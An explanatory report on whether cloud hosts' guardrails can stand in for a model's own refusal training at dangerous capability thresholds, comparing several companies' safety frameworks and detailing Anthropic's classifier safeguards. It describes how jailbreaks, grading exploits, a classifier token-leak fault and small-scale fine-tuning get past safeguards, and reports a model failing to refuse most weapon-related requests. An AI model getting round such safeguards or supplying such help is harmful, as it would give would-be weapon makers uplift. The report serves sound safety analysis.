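# Can a hosting platform's guardrails stand in for a model's own safeguards at dangerous capability levels?

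## Where safeguards sit between a model and its users

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which describe dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the protections the company will put in place before releasing a model that has them. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

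Many customers reach these models through a cloud platform rather than directly from the developer. The company whose service runs the model is its host. Platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform put filters, usage policies and customer checks around the models they offer. These controls are platform-level guardrails. The developer builds model-level safeguards into the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests. Because a framework makes release conditional on protection, a developer whose model refuses unreliably, or a host that offers someone else's model, has a practical reason to ask how much of that protection the platform can supply.

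### What a capability threshold triggers

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or forbids deployment. One of the most common thresholds concerns help with biological weapons. In OpenAI's version, which METR reproduces, a model crosses the "High" threshold when it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the area, meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The help counts only if it goes beyond what tools available in 2021, such as search engines, offered. This added ability is called uplift.

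Novices are a concern because lack of skill has kept most people from making such weapons. A model on general sale that supplied the missing skill would lower that barrier for everyone at once. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading developers, adds that such harms may be sudden and irreversible. Developers may then have no time to react after the first misuse, so the safeguards have to be in place before release.

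Dangerous capabilities alone do not bar a model's release. The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds in sequence. A developer whose model crosses the capability threshold must add safeguards, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company similarly does not deploy a model at the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A test of remaining risk does not by itself determine where the safeguards must sit or who must run them.

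Developers have already acted on these triggers without waiting for proof. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI therefore scaled up testing of its safeguards and paused internal work that fell short of new security rules. It had strengthened its safeguards in a similar way in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

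### The path of one request

When a customer of a cloud platform asks a model about a dangerous pathogen, the question passes several points where somebody could stop it, and the information available differs at each.

The first safeguards apply to the customer's account. At this stage the host can know who is paying, how to reach them and perhaps where they are, but not what they will ask. It can refuse the customer or limit which models the customer may use. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale, but only approved partners can use Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of the models to which the company applies extra policies. The account holder is often a business whose own users type the questions, so the host may know its customer well but know nothing about the person asking. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes the customer responsible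 for what those end users enter.

The usage terms forbid certain uses but don't block them on their own. They deter people who care about breaking a contract and give the host grounds to cut off anyone who breaks it. On Bedrock, a customer must obey both the model developer's terms and Amazon's, as AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* explains.

Next comes the input filter, a classifier that runs as a separate program, judges whether the prompt is harmful, and can block it. Microsoft runs prompts through such filters in real time, with configurable thresholds. What a filter can stop depends on what its makers built it to detect. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a host's classifier that examines only the images in a request, and only for child sexual abuse material. It would not block our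 typed question about a pathogen. Google notes that this classifier is separate from the safety filters that come with Anthropic's models.

The model then receives the prompt. It keeps no memory of earlier requests, so it works only from the text the customer's application sends with this one. It may refuse, or it may lack the knowledge to answer if the developer kept the relevant material out of the training data. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent) can still bring it out. Filtering the training data leaves less to bring out, but a user can supply the missing material in the prompt or through further training. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) acknowledges this limit of filtering.

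An output filter checks the model's answer, so it can catch a harmful reply to a question that looked innocent. It can also act before the reply is complete. An October 2024 plan preserved on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) describes classifiers that update their score with each fragment of text, so that the service can cut an answer off partway.

A log may be kept after the answer has gone out. It can't block that answer, but without a log nobody can examine a customer's requests together, and Anthropic points out that some misuse shows only across many requests. Whether a log exists depends on the model and the customer. AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode in which Amazon writes no prompts or answers to durable storage, but not every customer can use it for every model. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some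 eligible customers. For most of the OpenAI models it offers, AWS keeps only what a classifier has flagged.

The last stage is review after the model has answered. At Microsoft, algorithms look for recurring signs of abuse and may pull a sample of the customer's prompts and answers. Other AI models review the sample, and authorised employees follow up where necessary. Microsoft may then throttle or suspend the account. It has approved some customers to opt out of human review and the storage of their prompts and answers, although automated checks may continue. Review can therefore stop later requests but not the one that prompted it, which is too late if a novice needed a single answer but may be early enough if they needed months of help.

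### Where a safeguard acts and who runs it

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, sorts these controls into three kinds. System safeguards keep people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep people from getting access at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. This division is sensible for planning a test, but it counts both refusal training and output filters as system safeguards, and the question here is whether a filter can stand in for refusal training.

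Safeguards are better classified by whether they act in the model's weights or around the model, and by whether the developer, the host or the customer runs them.

| | Developer | Host | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In the weights** | Filtered training data, refusal training | Further training, if the host holds the weights and may alter them | Fine-tuning, which can add refusals or wear them away |
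| **Around the model** | Classifiers, review of flagged traffic, approval of partners | Content filters, account checks, abuse monitoring, suspension | Filter settings, extra classifiers in the application, checks on end users |

Some controls do not fit neatly into the grid. A linear probe, for example, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal calculations instead of its text. It belongs in the lower row because it does not change the model's weights, but only a party with access to the internal calculations can use one. A host that reaches a model through the developer's interface therefore could not attach a probe.

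The same kind of classifier can also fall in different cells. When Anthropic sells Claude through its own service, it is both developer and host, so it makes no difference whether a filter belongs to the model's maker or to the platform. The distinction matters on Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes Claude as hosted on Azure, with Anthropic operating the inference (the running of the model). Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that customers can choose Azure's infrastructure or Anthropic's, and that Anthropic remains the operator in Foundry. According to InfoQ (2026), automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's Trust and Safety staff even with the Azure option. A safeguard can therefore run in Microsoft's data centre and still belong in the developer's column.

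On Bedrock, one control moved from the model's developer to the platform within months. When Claude Fable 5 arrived there in June 2026, AWS required customers to opt into sharing data with the model's provider. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would hold prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. Data from earlier Claude models had stayed inside AWS. By November, according to the European edition of AWS's documentation, AWS stored the data and carried out the human review itself, and did not share retained data with the developer. The retention period barely changed, but the new reviewers presumably had different information to compare flagged requests with. A reviewer at Anthropic might recognise a pattern from another platform, while a reviewer at AWS can consult the customer's account.

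Customers can run classifiers as well. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are ready-made classifiers that others can put in front of a model, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that anyone can make a simple one by prompting an ordinary open model. The grid records who operates a classifier, who may not be the one who trained it.

### Three hosting cases

How much a host can do depends on its relation to the model, and three cases recur.

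A host may serve its own models, as Amazon does on Bedrock. The same company then trains the model, decides whether it has crossed a threshold, and controls every stage of the request. It can make trade-offs between safeguards with full knowledge of each. Amazon's framework, as METR quotes it, combines measures from both rows of the grid, including training-data screening, alignment training, and filters on inputs and outputs.

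A host may instead serve another developer's closed model, whose weights are not published. The developer determines whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and its framework sets the conditions for release, but requests pass partly or wholly through another company's systems. The division of labour can vary within one platform. In Microsoft's Foundry, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and does not make customers' prompts available to OpenAI, whereas Anthropic operates Claude. Anthropic tries to cover these different arrangements by having its policies for models that cross certain capability thresholds "follow the model" onto every platform that offers it, whichever company runs it there.

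The remaining case is a host that serves a model with downloadable weights. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older version of the Foundry portal, describes three ways to use a model from its catalogue. Microsoft can host the model behind an interface and, if content filtering is enabled, screen prompts and outputs. The customer can run the weights on dedicated Azure machines that the customer manages, or download the model and run it anywhere, taking responsibility for how it processes data. Guardrails on the hosted interface do not apply to a downloaded copy. More generally, METR says that safeguards on deployment work only while the developer securely holds the weights. Hosts may also watch open models less closely. For example, AWS keeps flagged traffic for OpenAI's models but exempts the gpt-oss models, whose weights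 OpenAI has published.

### What "substitute" could mean

Substituting a guardrail for a model-level safeguard can mean either replacement or compensation. In replacement, the model has no working protection of its own against the danger, so the platform must provide all of it. In compensation, the model refuses, but not reliably, and the platform has to catch enough of what gets past it.

Suppose a filter misses 10 of every 100 harmful attempts. If it replaces the model's refusals, 10 attempts succeed. If it is added to a model that itself fails to refuse 10 attempts in 100, the share that succeeds is the model's failure rate multiplied by the rate at which the filter misses those particular attempts. If the filter's misses are unrelated to the model's, that is a tenth of a tenth, or 1 attempt in 100. If the same attempts get past both, 10 still succeed and the second layer adds nothing.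 The model and the filter would each get the same separate scores in both cases. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly describes testing safeguards in combination as well as individually.

In either sense, a different company may also end up operating the safeguards. A developer that relies on its own classifiers to make up for weak refusals has moved protection from the weights to the systems around the model. If it relies on a host's classifiers, another company also operates that protection, and evidence about the developer's classifiers does not carry over to the host's.

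A guardrail that a host added to compensate for a model's imperfect refusals can end up replacing them if a customer fine-tunes the model. Some hosts allow fine-tuning, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo refusal training. Microsoft applies a platform-level guardrail to these changes in the weights by evaluating fine-tuned models for harmful responses and recording each as deployable or not deployable.

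## What the frameworks require of a safeguard

A framework can require specific protections, such as refusal training or a classifier, or it can require an outcome, such as a low enough risk of catastrophe, and let the developer choose how to reach it. Any control that works can help the developer meet an outcome requirement, including one that a cloud platform runs. A framework that requires specific protections could either exclude platform-level guardrails or demand them.

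The most relevant frameworks are those of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which run the large cloud platforms, and of Anthropic and OpenAI, which make many of the models sold on them. These frameworks mostly require safeguards to achieve certain results, and none makes refusal training a condition of release. Anthropic's comes closest to prescribing a particular protection against misuse, namely classifiers.

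### Whose models the frameworks cover

Hosting a model does not bring it under the host's framework. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* applies to "frontier AI models developed by Amazon". Amazon sells Claude on Bedrock, but Anthropic's policy sets the requirement for Claude's safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* likewise cover each company's own models.

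Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, also governs "first party frontier model development". The framework extends to another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Microsoft must then run its first round of tests, which look for general abilities, such as advanced reasoning, that tend to come before dangerous ones. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computing power the original took, it sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

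The exception covers large retraining projects but not the small-scale fine-tuning that removes refusals, since training on a few dozen examples uses a tiny fraction of that computing power. It also applies to fine-tuning by Microsoft, not by Microsoft's customers. Microsoft goes further for its own models, repeating its deeper tests when a model's risk changes materially, and it gives the ability to fine-tune the model as an example of such a change.

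So if a host distributes a model whose developer has no framework, no framework requires safeguards for that model at a capability threshold. The host may still apply its ordinary rules. Microsoft, for instance, has a broader governance programme for all the AI models and systems it develops and deploys, but that programme doesn't include the threshold test.

### When the duty begins

The companies also set different thresholds. A model reaches Microsoft's "High" level for CBRN weapons if it gives meaningful uplift either to a medium-skilled person (such as someone with a science or engineering education) who wants to develop and deliver a known weapon, or to an expert working on a new one. Amazon's threshold is more demanding, because a model crosses it only if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon.

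The baseline for measuring uplift also differs between frameworks. Google uses a world without generative AI, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Amazon uses other publicly available research and tools. If those tools include other AI models, Amazon's threshold could become harder to cross as its competitors' models improve.

How a framework treats inconclusive tests may matter more than any of this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was unlikely to reach it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document that shares its name with Microsoft's, describes the same caution, and OpenAI acted on it with Astra in August 2026. Amazon's safeguard duty, by contrast, begins only when evaluations demonstrate that a model has reached the threshold.

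*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, was below all three of the company's thresholds, which concern CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The clause requiring safeguards therefore did not apply.

The biology results were more worrying than that verdict suggests. Nemesys Insights, an outside reviewer, asked Nova Premier 120 questions about synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts scored each response. The model refused 17% of the questions outright and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 questions directly, including 44 that the experts had marked as questions it should definitely not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded, from what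 it called a limited exploratory analysis, that the model routinely showed an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats.

Nova Premier thus passed because the reviewers thought it wasn't capable enough to cross the threshold, not because it refused well. Krishna and colleagues report that it failed to refuse 61% of the requests it should have refused. If a more capable model refused as poorly, Amazon would have to retrain it or rely heavily on filters. Under a rule that treats doubtful cases as crossing the threshold, the Nemesys finding might already have triggered the requirement for safeguards.

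The Nova Premier evaluation also mixed two steps that Amazon's framework separates: a "maximal capability" evaluation, which finds the limit of what a model can do, and a later evaluation of the safeguards. In one hacking exercise, content filters stopped the model before it could finish, and the evaluation described this as limiting the model's potential for practical attacks. METR, which reviewed the tests on automated research, noted that filters were running during some of them and recommended repeating certain tests with the safeguards off.

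If a host that develops its own models leaves a filter on during a capability test, the filter can help keep a model below the threshold. The host then doesn't have to prove that the filter is good enough to serve as a required safeguard. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic guarded against this by testing capabilities on models without safety mechanisms such as refusal training.

### Whether "the model" includes its filters

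Once a model has crossed the threshold, Microsoft requires the model's risk to be "low or medium" after mitigation. This requirement is about results, but Microsoft defines its risk levels by what a model does. At the low level for CBRN weapons, the model either doesn't respond to questions about developing and delivering them or responds only with public information. At the medium level, it gives some help to someone who already has PhD-level expertise. The higher levels specify who gets meaningful uplift from the model.

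Suppose a model will explain to a science graduate how to make a known weapon, but a filter on the platform blocks every such explanation. Under a literal reading, the model's risk remains high despite the filter, because the model still responds. Under a wider reading, the rating applies to the service as users experience it, so the filter lowers the risk.

Microsoft's text gives some support to both readings. After mitigation, the company re-evaluates the model to ensure that its "capabilities are rated low or medium", and a filter doesn't alter a model's capabilities. Microsoft's four examples of safety mitigations also leave out input and output filters, although its cloud platform runs them. The examples are:

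- harm refusal, so that the model does not return dangerous information to a user;
- deployment guidance, which tells customers about the model's limits, prohibited uses and remaining risks;
- monitoring, response and remediation, including abuse monitoring;
- phased release, in which a group of trusted users gets the model first.

The wider reading is still more plausible. Of harm refusal, monitoring and phased release, only harm refusal clearly changes how the model answers. The other two leave the model unchanged, so they could never lower its rating if the rating covered only the model. Microsoft also says that its overall risk assessment includes the effect of "potential system-level mitigations". A filter can probably count as a safeguard, but a team relying on one without refusal training would have to argue against the plain wording of the risk levels.

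That team would need to persuade the executives responsible for Microsoft's AI governance, or their delegates, who make the final decision. The recommendation they receive must argue that mitigation has reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the model can be released securely with its mitigations and documentation. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it promises to pause development and deployment.

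Amazon is much clearer about filters. It lists runtime moderation alongside its training measures, such as making a model resist malicious fine-tuning by customers. It calls the moderation systems "a first and last line of defense" and values them because staff can update them quickly after discovering a new threat or a gap in the model's training.

Amazon requires that safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks", for example by preventing malicious actors from reliably eliciting the dangerous capability. This example fits a filter as well as it fits refusal training, because it concerns what an attacker can extract rather than the knowledge stored in the model. If the safeguards fall short, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has added more.

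Google similarly allows a deployment to go ahead if the evidence suggests that the added likelihood of harm has come down to "an acceptable level". Its examples of safeguards include further safety training, monitoring, action against abusive accounts, identity checks, finding and fixing jailbreaks, and bug bounties (rewards for people who report weaknesses). Of these, only safety training clearly changes the model's weights. A model at one of Google's critical thresholds also needs a safety case, a structured argument that its remaining risk is acceptable.

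OpenAI requires "robust and effective safeguards" before it deploys a model at the High threshold. To decide whether they suffice, the company estimates how likely severe harm would be in the actual deployment with those safeguards in place. Controls around the model could therefore count. The appendix on safeguards labels them as illustrative in its title.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework does not define the standard that safeguards must meet at its Critical threshold, so a host could not satisfy the requirement however good its filters were. Instead, the framework commits the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

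### From seven criteria to a strong argument

Anthropic's policy has gone back and forth between means and results. The first version, in 2023, detailed specific safeguards. In October 2024 the company made its requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". The 2025 version kept that approach in its ASL-3 deployment standard, which applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. The central test was whether the safeguards were robust to persistent attempts at misuse. To pass it, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria:

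1. Map the threats and the ways in which an adversary could catastrophically misuse the system.
2. Build a series of defensive layers, each designed to catch attempts that earlier ones miss.
3. Show through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe.
4. Find and fix jailbreaks and other breaches quickly enough to keep them from meaningfully increasing that ability.
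5. Decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk remains acceptable, and review the system regularly.
6. Set criteria for giving trusted users a version with reduced safeguards, and show that other controls provide equivalent assurance.
7. Document how the model will meet the criteria on a partner's platform.

The requirement for several layers of safeguards is the main constraint on design. It rules out relying on a single content filter, however accurate, but does not require any layer to be built into the model's weights.

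In October 2024 Anthropic described a four-layer plan for meeting the standard: access controls, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower classifiers that examine answers in more depth afterwards, and a process for detecting and responding to jailbreaks. All four operate outside the model. Anthropic's models also had refusal training, because the lower ASL-2 standard already included it. The plan was therefore meant to compensate for imperfect refusals, not to replace them, but the text of the standard would have let a developer argue for replacing them.

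In a footnote to the red-teaming criterion, Anthropic warned that the criterion might be difficult or impossible to meet if the company released a model's weights or gave untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning. If Anthropic could not meet the standard immediately, the policy let it temporarily block certain answers, switch to a weaker model for the dangerous subject or make its monitoring more sensitive, as long as these measures gave the same level of assurance. Otherwise, Anthropic would withdraw the model.

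Version 3 replaced this structure in February 2026. Anthropic explained that tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed thresholds, and that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the standards for more capable models. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry.

For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the filters the company built for this purpose. It also lists access controls for trusted users, red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence and security measures, but not refusal training. Anthropic may change the specifics but promises protection at least as robust, so a platform-level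 guardrail is now the company's baseline for judging any alternative.

The recommendation for the industry, in contrast, is that a developer should make a strong case that access to its products, or theft of its weights, will not make individuals and fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on the model's behaviour "and/or" measures to detect and act on misuse quickly, with evidence that attackers can't easily keep getting round them. The "and/or" matters for a host because it means a developer could in principle rest its case on fast detection, with no restriction on what the model will say.

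For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those for the previous threshold, applied to a wider range of uses. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry at this level, under which even well-funded, well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. A filter that is adequate against novices may therefore fall short of that standard.

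The rewrite also loosened what Anthropic must do if its mitigations fall short. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay development and deployment to meet them mainly in specified situations, such as when it has a clear lead in highly capable models. The four versions that followed by July 2026 revised the threshold for new weapons and the rules on reporting and outside review, but retained the promise about classifiers.

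### What the European code adds

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the safety and security framework that the company maintains under the code, and it also serves as the framework that California's frontier AI law requires. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation and says the newer document applies it to legal duties.

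OpenAI again judges safeguards by their results. It will not deploy a covered model if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". The legal document's tiers for CBRN weapons repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s thresholds almost word for word, but its definition of serious harm is much broader. It includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

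Two of OpenAI's provisions are relevant to hosting. The company tailors its mitigations to how it releases and distributes a model, so its safeguards can differ between its own service and a cloud platform. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. If the reasoning relied on a host's filter, a customer's ability to switch the filter off would be an obvious condition to record.

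OpenAI leans towards controls around the model for one type of risk, harmful manipulation. It considers many forms of this, including covert campaigns to influence opinion, "best addressed through system level mitigations" such as monitoring after release. But it contrasts these mitigations with tests before deployment, and does not claim that monitoring makes refusals unnecessary. The preference also does not extend to its tiers for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

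### How much protection is enough

Several of these tests allow a safeguard to fail occasionally. Amazon's example refers to "reliable elicitation". Anthropic's 2025 criterion was about attackers who could "consistently" extract dangerous help, and its 2026 recommendation is about whether they can get round the safeguards "reliably" and "sustainably". None of the companies states what share of attacks a safeguard must stop, so a host has no numerical target.

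Anthropic said it set no pass mark in its 2025 policy because the right one would depend on other factors, such as the quality of monitoring and how fast the company could respond to a jailbreak. A filter that lets some attacks through may be acceptable if staff notice them and close the gap within hours, but unacceptable if nobody is monitoring. A test of results therefore applies to all the safeguards together, and a host cannot pass it by quoting one filter's score.

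Some companies also take other developers' models into account. Google may judge a deployment less risky if an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already available to anyone. Microsoft considers how much uplift a model provides beyond existing tools, including models with downloadable weights. This is reasonable because a new model adds little danger if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But it means that a guardrail may be accepted because a competitor's is worse, and each company can use the others to justify its own. Anthropic also permits this reasoning, but if it plays a major role in a risk report, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

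Each company judges its own safeguards. An internal governance body decides at Google, and senior leadership decides at Amazon. At OpenAI, executives decide, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 critique, objected that the sections on safeguards in OpenAI's framework mostly gave no level of assurance, and that the framework was therefore not much of a commitment.

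The objection applies generally to tests of results. An outsider can check whether a classifier is running, but can't judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable without the developer's evidence and, on a cloud platform, perhaps the host's. The argument for tests of results is that a fixed list of controls may go out of date. Anthropic came to regard lists for future models as "overly rigid", but accepts that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument. It suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

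### The requirements side by side

In the table, "alone" means without a working safeguard in the model's weights. The term applies only to misuse by people who reach the model through a service. All five companies also set security measures against theft of the weights, and a content filter does not protect against such theft.

| Framework | Models covered | Test | May platform-level guardrails count? | May they count alone? |
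|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Its own frontier models, and others it fine-tunes with over a third of the original computing power | Low or medium risk after mitigation | Probably; monitoring and phased release are examples, but filters are not | Doubtful; the risk levels describe what the model answers or enables |
| Amazon | Frontier models Amazon developed | Safeguards appropriately mitigate the risk, for example by preventing reliable elicitation | Yes; runtime moderation is an example | The text leaves this open |
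| Anthropic, 2025 | Its own models at the ASL-3 level | Robust to persistent attempts at misuse, under seven criteria | Yes | One guardrail cannot; the text leaves open whether several can |
| Anthropic, 2026, company plan | Its own models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as robust as its existing ones, including classifiers | Yes; the plan requires classifiers | The text leaves this open |
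| Anthropic, 2026, industry recommendation | Any frontier developer's models at the same threshold | A strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | Yes | Yes in principle, if the argument is strong enough |
| Google, April 2026 | Its own frontier models | Added likelihood of harm at an acceptable level | Yes; most of its examples work around the model | The text leaves this open |
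| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Its own models | At High, severe risk sufficiently minimised; at Critical, a halt until a standard exists | At High, yes; at Critical, there is no standard to meet | At High, the text leaves this open |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | Its general-purpose models with systemic risk | Remaining risk within acceptable levels | Yes | The text leaves this open |

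## Classifiers built for one dangerous capability

The best-documented safeguard outside a model's weights is a set of classifiers that Anthropic put around Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They target one kind of misuse, which is getting help with weapons of mass destruction. On Anthropic's own service, they are also a platform-level guardrail. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these Constitutional Classifiers as "central" to its first deployment under the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for that standard, but could not rule it out.

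Refusal training had proved too easy to bypass. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions in a harmful domain, were widely available, and almost anyone could use them. The attacker Anthropic had in mind had a basic technical education and needed dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such a person usually can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak helps them only if it keeps working and leaves the model's answers accurate and detailed. Anthropic aimed to make such jailbreaks rare and hard to find, but did not promise to block every harmful answer.

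### From written rules to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. For chemical weapons, the classifiers should block help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. The permitted categories keep the classifiers from blocking the whole subject.

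A "helpful-only" model, which was trained to be useful but not trained to refuse, then writes questions and answers in every category. Anthropic multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known types of jailbreak. It also has a model invent further attacks, and adds harmless exchanges collected from contractors. To cover a new threat, staff can change the rules and generate new training data.

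Anthropic uses this data to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and learns to block harmful questions. It also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because the output classifier might not recognize a coded answer as harmful.

After every token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, the output classifier uses the text so far to estimate how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the service stops the answer, but the user has already seen the earlier tokens.

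By the later stages of training, the classifier's prediction at token *t* is the highest score so far, max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ), where *s*ᵢ is the score after token *i*. Harmless text later in the answer cannot lower this maximum, so a single confident false alarm makes the prediction wrong for the rest of the answer. The classifier therefore learns to raise its score only when there is good evidence. Training starts with the individual scores and shifts gradually to the maximum, because training on the maximum alone can be unstable.

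Slower classifiers examine traffic after the user has received the answer. Because nobody is waiting, Anthropic can use more powerful models, which can be more accurate. Anthropic can then use the results to find jailbreaks in use and measure how often the faster classifiers err, but only where the service stores the traffic.

### What attackers achieved

Anthropic first tested a prototype on invited attackers. Anthropic accepted 405 of 800 applicants, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A grading model compared each answer with a helpful-only model's answer, and half the detail counted as a success. Participants submitted 113 reports in an estimated 4,720 hours. None succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded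 on more than six.

The result was strong, but the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues also found that many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that mentioned enough of the expected details by chance. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer. A host that installed the same classifiers would have to test its own installation for similar faults.

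Anthropic then opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. It reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and that four of them answered all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. The 339 excludes everyone who failed the first question, so the success rate among all who tried was lower than 4 in 339.

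The participants got feedback from the grader on how well they were doing, which a real attacker would lack. Even so, they had to adapt their methods from question to question, and those who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours for the last one. Still, a skilled person could defeat the classifiers completely in little more than a working week. The classifiers are a serious obstacle for a novice working alone but a modest one for a well-funded group.

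Anthropic argues that successful jailbreaks also made the answers worse. On seven of the eight questions, the answers that passed scored lower on average than those of a helpful-only model. On the sixth, for example, they scored 6.0 against 9.6. On the second question the jailbreaks scored higher, at 4.8 against 4.4, although Anthropic calls the helpful-only scores "consistently much higher". It also concedes that participants moved on as soon as they passed, which probably explains part of the gap.

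In a small trial, Anthropic directly tested whether a jailbroken model helps novices. It asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The people using the model without safeguards wrote significantly better plans than the other two groups. Those with the jailbreak did about as well as those with internet search, despite having an extra day. The result suggests this jailbreak badly damaged the model's usefulness. With eight people in each group and only one jailbreak, the trial is weak evidence about other jailbreaks, and Anthropic warns against generalizing to them.

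### Coverage and false positives

The attackers in these two programmes faced earlier classifiers, not the ones Anthropic deployed. For the release candidate, the version it was preparing to launch, Anthropic relied partly on automated tests. One used recorded attacks that had drawn out at least half the detail of a helpful-only answer. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for an older system in which thousands of hours of red-teaming had found no universal jailbreak. In another test, Anthropic applied known types of jailbreak to 25 harmful biology questions, and the release candidate blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts. Recorded attacks can show that a new system is better at blocking known attacks, but they can't adapt to it as a person would.

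Anthropic also used two public tests to check how much hazardous biology the classifiers detect. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to dangerous weapons, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of WMDP questions and 72.3% of VCT questions. A question counted as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

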